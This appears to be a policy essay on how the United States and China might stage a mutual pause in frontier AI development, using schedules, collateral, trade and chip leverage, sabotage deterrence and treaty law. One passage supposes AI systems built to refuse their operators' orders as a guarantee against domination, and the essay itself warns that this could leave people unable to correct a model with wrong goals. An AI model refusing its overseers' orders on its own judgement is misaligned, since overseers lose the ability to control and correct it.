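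Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only days. Both can be right, because Anthropic could fall six weeks behind OpenAI with its next model while AI progress overall barely slows.

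A waiting period suits a step-by-step pause because governments can adjust it. They could begin with 14 days, extend it to 30 and then 60 as the other side reciprocated, and cancel it the same day if the other side stopped. But outsiders can hardly see whether a company is keeping to it. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check, but Beijing would have to believe them, and Washington has no comparable evaluators to rely on inside Chinese companies.

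### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is an illustration that neither government has proposed. It assumes that China would need eight months to catch up after a full American halt, and that the United States would need two months to restart. It also assumes that a slowdown reduces the American lead in proportion to the lost speed, so a month at half speed reduces it by half a month.

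| American step | American speed afterwards | China does the same by | Step lapses if China hasn't | Most that the US can lose by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1: 60-day wait for new models, and a list of large data centres | 75% | March 1 | March 15 | 0.4 months |
| April 1: only a quarter of the usual compute for training and research, and inspectors at listed sites | 50% | May 1 | May 15 | 0.75 months |
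| June 1: full pause, with limits on connections between groups of chips | 0 | July 1 | July 15 | 1.5 months, plus the restart |

The 75 per cent figure is a guess, while the 50 per cent figure comes from Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

If China keeps every promise, the United States loses about one month of its lead in total because of China's one-month delay at each stage. Suppose instead that China pretends to comply but continues at full speed, and Washington finds out on August 1. By then, the three steps have reduced the US lead by 0.5, 1 and 2 months. China needs another 4.5 months to catch up and the United States needs two to restart, which leaves 2.5 months to spare. If the United States had stopped completely on February 1, it would have lost six of its eight months and needed the other two to restart. If China needed seven months to catch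 up instead of eight, the step-by-step pause would leave 1.5 months to spare, but after an immediate halt the United States would restart one month too late.

Three rules would govern a restart, and they would apply equally if the United States broke its promises:

1. If China misses a deadline, the American step lapses on the date in the table without a new decision by the president. Both countries go back to the previous stage.
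2. If inspectors find a large undeclared training run, the other state may restart at once. The accused state has 30 days to open the site and explain. If inspectors accept the explanation, both return to the stage they had reached.
3. From August 1, the pause runs in terms of 90 days, which both states must renew. If one refuses, the other is free to restart immediately.

The automatic lapse means Washington doesn't have to declare that talks have failed, which it would be reluctant to do. Going back one stage avoids what happened with North Korea, where the penalty for one violation destroyed the whole agreement. Because the terms are renewable, neither state knows which month will be the last. The terms should probably get shorter as the pause goes on, because both countries' growing stocks of chips leave less time to respond.

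China always moves second in this schedule, so it can watch each American step before matching it. It still takes some risk because it can't take back a list of its data centres or what inspectors have learned inside them. Beijing might therefore prefer to reveal fewer sites at first.

The third step is the weak point. Cheating on the first two would gain China little, so if China meant to exploit the pause, it would keep those promises and wait for June. The schedule limits what the United States loses before it detects cheating, if AI keeps advancing at roughly its present speed. If a secret programme automated AI research that summer, a few weeks could be worth far more than the table allows for, and 2.5 months might not be enough. It would be safer to complete the steps well before AI systems can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's earliest estimate for the full automation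 of coding, a milestone towards that, is 2027, so a schedule that starts in February of that year might already leave little margin.

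## Leverage, collateral and the leader's promise in return

A state that meant to exploit a pause would keep its early promises and cheat at the last step, where it has the most to gain. The state that pauses first can make cheating less attractive by arranging for the second state to lose something it values if it cheats. In an earlier example, the second state valued exploiting the pause at 5 and joining it at 4. A penalty worth more than 1 would make joining the better choice, provided that it applied only if the second state cheated.

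### Hostages, collateral and escrow

Rulers used to seal a peace by exchanging hostages, often their own children. Schelling saw this as a way to make a promise binding where no court could enforce it. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier that builds a factory to serve one customer stands to lose money if that customer cancels. But if the customer has paid for some of the specialised machines, the customer also loses money by cancelling.

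Williamson noticed that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. A king who loves two daughters equally should therefore send the plainer one as a hostage, since her captor will be less inclined to keep her. By this test AI chips are poor collateral, because a rival would want to keep them. Chips that the rival could destroy but not use would be better. China's holdings of American government debt are also poor collateral, since the United States would save money by refusing to repay.

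An escrow agent, a neutral party that holds the asset for both sides, removes that temptation. The agent must still be willing to enforce the forfeiture if one side cheats, and few small countries would want to do that to the United States or China.

Suppose a cheat has a chance *d* of being caught and losing collateral worth *H*. Collateral deters cheating when

*dH* > *T* − *R*.

With *T* at 5, *R* at 4 and *d* at 0.5, the collateral must be worth more than 2. If cheating could win a decisive advantage worth 100, the collateral would have to be worth more than 192, and no state would put up that much for a pause worth only 4.

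### Throttling trade

A state can also threaten a penalty without taking anything in advance. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't accept permanent second place, and they want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual slowdown. If the lost trade were worth 1.5 to China, its payoff from exploiting an American pause would fall from 5 to 3.5, and it would do better by joining the pause.

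An American pause wouldn't weaken the threat of trade sanctions at first, because trade doesn't depend on who has the newest model. It might even strengthen the threat, because Japan and the European Union would probably find it easier to support sanctions against a country that refused to pause if the United States had already done so.

China can retaliate against trade restrictions. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes how China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has already withheld critical minerals and magnets as leverage. A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, while trade restrictions may take years to change a government's mind. The United States would have five to seven months for them to work. It could save some of that time by agreeing on the restrictions with its allies before pausing, so that the restrictions would take effect as soon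 as China missed a deadline.

The threat is also weakest when it matters most, because a government that expected to win a decisive advantage within months would not give it up to save its exports.

### Chips as a threat and a reward

Chips are the traded goods most directly relevant to a pause. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that let Chinese customers buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, up to half the number that Americans buy. AI Frontiers estimated that this could total 2 million chips. In November the administration tightened controls by requiring licences for Chinese firms that rent American chips in overseas data centres.

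Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates the effects of two American policies by 2030. Under the first, Washington makes deals with China and steers Chinese firms towards renting computing power from the big American cloud companies. Under the second, it enforces strict controls on chip sales, smuggling and renting. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use under each policy.

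| | China's own chip production grows slowly | It grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

The difference between the rows is roughly Washington's bargaining leverage. If Chinese production grows slowly, strict controls would leave Chinese firms with less than a third of the computing power they would have under deal-making. If it grows fast, they would still have about three-fifths. The strength of the threat in 2030 therefore depends largely on how much China's own factories produce, whether or not the United States pauses.

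However, Washington needs the controls to slow China while its own laboratories are idle, and it would have to relax them to reward China for stopping. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would widen the compute gap in 2027 from six-fold to 12-fold. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, this would slow Chinese research by 29 per cent. In the simple version of Gan's formula, a follower that gets 41 per cent of its progress from copying would then catch up in about ten months instead of 7.7. Giving up strict enforcement would therefore shorten the first mover's response window by more than two months.

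Renting computing power to China is a safer reward for the United States to offer than selling it chips. Washington can't recall a chip that has reached Shanghai, but an American cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. The company could also check what its Chinese customers were doing and refuse to run frontier training. Beijing would see those advantages too, and might prefer owning fewer chips to renting more.

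A rule for chip sales would also have to depend on whether China pauses. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow sales only while the United States has at least ten times China's computing power, so China could not earn more chips by pausing. The ratio is hard to measure, too. AI Frontiers notes that the American government expected the Chinese company Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

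Beijing may also doubt that chip sales depend much on its behaviour. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". If China can get chips by buying more soybeans, it has less reason to stop a training run for them. Rhodium expects Washington to waver between the two policies, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation, so Beijing may doubt that a threat to cut off chips would last.

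### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, proposed a harsher form of leverage. They expect that a state which sees a rival racing for dominance will sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds, and that knowing this will deter both states from racing. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

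A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil training runs. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants and, as a last resort, bomb data centres or threaten other targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such attacks already acts as a deterrent by default, because AI projects are so hard to protect. To make this deterrence more stable, they want states to agree in advance what each kind of attack means, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

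They also reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that would trigger one, and that states will break any treaty that isn't backed by force. A state might accept this argument and still pause first, relying on sabotage instead of a promise if its rival kept going.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that sabotage would restrain the United States from pursuing superintelligence. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the American project succeeded, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay the project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

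If the United States had paused and China were racing, some of these figures would change. Delaney thinks a state would be more likely to give in if the saboteur limited its own AI too, and a first mover would already have done so. But according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. The article also warns that a spy agency might mistake a national cloud computing project for a bid for dominance, or miss a better training method. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025, although they had been watching China's AI industry for years.

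Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that either country would carry out the threat. He points out that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for striking. A state that feared an attack might also hurry to finish first. Delaney replies that ambiguous threats can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but the possibility makes them more careful.

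A successful attack on the rival's laboratories would give a paused state more time. Suppose the United States has paused and needs two months to restart, while China needs eight to catch up. The United States then has a margin of six months. An attack that sets China back three months extends the margin to nine. But if China retaliates against American data centres and the restart then takes five months, the margin returns to six and the two countries are in conflict.

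The threat of sabotage would also weaken during the pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a large project may use so many AI systems to find and fix its weaknesses that even a state couldn't easily attack it. China's defences would keep improving, while American hacking tools would improve only as people got more out of existing models. So if the United States meant to rely on sabotage, it would have to act early, when it had the least evidence that China was cheating.

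Sabotage also conflicts with security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the main projects would have to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet vulnerable enough for rival governments to observe and damage them. A paused leader, however, wants its model weights to be as secure as possible.

Mazarr prefers making attacks less rewarding. Under this plan, the United States and China would spread out and protect their data centres, prepare their societies to cope with disruption, and promise not to strike each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience as a deterrent. A state could keep strengthening its power grid and banks during a pause, which would reduce its losses if its rival cheated. But Mazarr's plan also requires continued investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, so it suits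 a slowdown better than a long halt.

### Why a threat needs a promise

Threats also fail because the target expects to suffer whatever it does. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that successful coercion needs a believable threat to punish defiance and a believable promise to spare a target that gives in. Because power makes the threat more believable but the promise less believable, powerful states need a reputation for restraint. In Monteiro's words, America's opponents must believe that they will be punished "if and only if they defy us".

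Reid Pauly, a political scientist, calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). In *The Art of Coercion*, which examines pressure on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, Pauly says that coercion by strong states works only about a third of the time. A target may also refuse because giving in would invite more demands. An H-Diplo/ISSF list of explanations credits Todd Sechser with the view that targets fight to protect their reputations against powerful states that can't bind themselves.

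The dilemma is easy to see in the trade example. Write *a* for the chance, in Beijing's eyes, that Washington throttles trade if China races, and *b* for the chance that it does so even if China stops. With a penalty worth 1.5, China stops when

1.5(*a* − *b*) > 1.

If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0, the left side is 1.05 and China stops. Suppose Washington then strengthens its threat by passing a sanctions law and hiring thousands of customs officers. Beijing now puts *a*, the chance of punishment for racing, at 0.9. But it also suspects that hawks will use the new powers even if China stops, so *b* rises to 0.3. The left side falls to 0.9, and China keeps racing.

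Beijing has some grounds for thinking *b* is high, because the United States has stated a goal that does not depend on whether China is racing. When the Biden administration imposed its chip controls in 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States would seek "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, according to AI Frontiers.

*Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly's doctoral thesis, is more hopeful, because it finds that a stronger threat doesn't always weaken the promise. It describes three ways to make the promise believable. In an AI deal they might work like this:

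1. **Separate the demands.** Washington would tie one set of penalties to frontier training alone, and would not use them in disputes over Taiwan, fentanyl or the trade deficit.
2. **Control the means of punishment.** The president would make sure that no department or committee could impose the penalties without him. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule for the Commerce Department, days before a summit, and Beijing may wonder who could have promised it that no such rule was coming.
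3. **Keep some of the bargain out of sight.** China could then present its pause as its own safety policy instead of a surrender.

Pausing first provides some assurance, because the United States would be asking others to do only what it had already done. But it doesn't settle what the United States would later do with its lead.

### Could the leader promise not to dominate?

China would stay behind if it joined a pause while trailing the United States. The United States would start with about nine times as much computing power as China and keep acquiring chips during the pause, so it could advance faster afterward than it did before. Beijing would want to know who decides when the pause ends, how fast each side may then go, and what happens to China if the United States wins.

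Patell and Guest study the last of these. Their immediate concern is that a rival afraid of American domination might attack first, but a rival deciding whether to join a pause also needs reassurance that the United States won't dominate it.

They identify two main difficulties. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that today's evidence is a weak basis for predicting how a government will act once nobody can restrain it. A $500 billion penalty might look enormous now but trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. The second, the type-shift problem, is that governments change. Voters may choose a more aggressive president, or the prospect of dominance may make the current one more aggressive. Even an honest statement by a peaceful administration can't rule this out.

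The most complete promise the United States could offer would be to make domination impossible in advance, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the abilities domination requires, such as designing new superweapons, or systems that refuse to use those abilities whatever their operators order. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. China could not easily confirm that the known systems had these limits, or that there were no secret systems without them. A model that designed only better drones and batteries might still help to win a war. The guarantee would also have to pass from each model to the next, which is rather dangerous because it could leave people unable to correct a model that had learned the wrong goals.

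A pause makes the leader's promise simpler. While it lasts, nobody builds the systems that might give a decisive advantage, so China needs to worry only about existing systems and the restart.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place some of its assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. In their simplest model, this works when the possible loss is at least as large as the gain from domination. The rival then doesn't need to find out whether it faces a peaceful government or an aggressive one.

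Three problems remain. If the United States gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break its promise. Nobody knows how large a deposit is enough. A country with a decisive advantage might also take the assets back. For example, if the deposit is worth 10 but an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of recovering it, the expected loss is only 4.

One proposal uses computing power as collateral. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host would seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. This would suit a pause fairly well, because the host could also switch the chips off if the United States restarted without cause. But if half of all American chips were abroad and the host wrongly judged a restart unjustified, American research would resume at only about 71 per cent of its full speed,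 assuming that speed scales with the square root of computing power. The United States would therefore want the host to accept evidence of Chinese cheating quickly.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic limits: weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and switches that would cut power to military data centres if their owner struck first. Both depend on sensors that neither side can fool. Otherwise, an opponent could disarm the United States by faking an American first strike.

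They conclude that the United States would find it very hard to make a believable promise to a rival that is certain it will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, but that a less certain rival is easier to reassure. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States subjugated it and 20 in a war to prevent this, so it fights when it thinks subjugation is more than 20 per cent likely. It sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get one if so, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 24 per cent chance of subjugation, so China fights. If a package of treaties, laws and collateral reduces the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the chance falls to 18 per cent and China doesn't fight. If China were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that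 the United States would get it, the package would have to reduce the last figure below 20 per cent.

The promise may not need to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs protection only until then. Delaney argues that even an all-powerful United States might lose more than it gained by subjugating China, but finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it had that power. That difficulty gives a second state a reason to prefer a pause that begins well before anyone is close to a decisive advantage.

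### Executive promise, statute or treaty

Domestic law can slow an ordinary change of policy, but it can't restrain a country that has grown too powerful for anyone to oppose. An American president can bind the United States in several ways.

| Form | Who must agree | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Executive promise | The president | Any president can withdraw it at once |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house against him | Congress passes another law, or the president uses any exceptions in it |
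| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own, usually after a notice period |

The Iran deal was an executive promise, and it lasted less than three years. Presidents have also ended treaties, which sound much firmer. *Superintelligence Strategy* praises the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences because it kept both superpowers open to retaliation. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, and Congress did not vote on the decision.

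Congress can make it harder for a president to leave a pause treaty. A December 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law could cover the treaty, with an exception for proven cheating so that it did not delay a necessary restart of development. After the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections, such a law would need support from both parties or enough votes to override Trump's veto. It would be hard to pass, but the broad support it needed would also make it hard for either party to repeal later.

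The notice period may matter more than the number of votes. If each state must give six months' notice of an unprovoked restart, and the other can restart within two months, neither gains much by leaving openly. A secret restart would count as cheating.

US laws on the use of force leave gaps. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president must report military action to Congress within 48 hours and normally end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. The Obama administration held that the bombing of Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities" under that law. Patell and Guest would require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, but they warn about the wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations lasting more than a week by members of the armed forces, so it would not have covered an AI-run attack that took an afternoon and involved no soldiers. They would also tighten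 the rules that let a president tell only eight members of Congress about some covert operations.

China has no elections that might replace Xi with an opponent of the pause, but it also has no independent court or parliament that could hold him to his word. China's promise would therefore have to rely more on foreign inspectors and collateral than an American promise would, since Beijing could at least watch an American law go through Congress.

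### Compensation for second place

A reward can have the same effect as a penalty. If the United States offered China benefits worth 1.5 for as long as it stayed in the pause, joining would be worth 5.5 instead of 4, which is more than the 5 China could get by exploiting the pause. China would have less reason to fear being punished even if it complied, and the United States would not have to be willing to start a trade war. But the United States would have to keep providing the benefits, and China might ask for more each year.

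The obvious offer is access to AI. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty so that everyone would keep access to current, beneficial AI applications while dangerous development stopped. The United States could go further and give Chinese hospitals, universities and companies good access to American models. This would make second place more comfortable for China, but Beijing, like Japan in the earlier example, would hesitate to rely on a service that Washington could cut off. Running copies in China instead would make it easier for Chinese developers to learn from the models.

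*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a more equal arrangement, in which the two countries would jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If both own the leading laboratory, neither has to accept second place. But the researchers of a state that paused first would take their best methods into the joint laboratory, and the state could not get those methods back if the partnership failed.

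A laboratory limited to safety research would be a less risky start. American and Chinese researchers would study existing models together, and both governments would learn the results at the same time. Some of the results would help either country build better products, so the American lead would shrink slightly. China would also gain more from staying in the laboratory than from renting a model, because its researchers would keep what they had learned.
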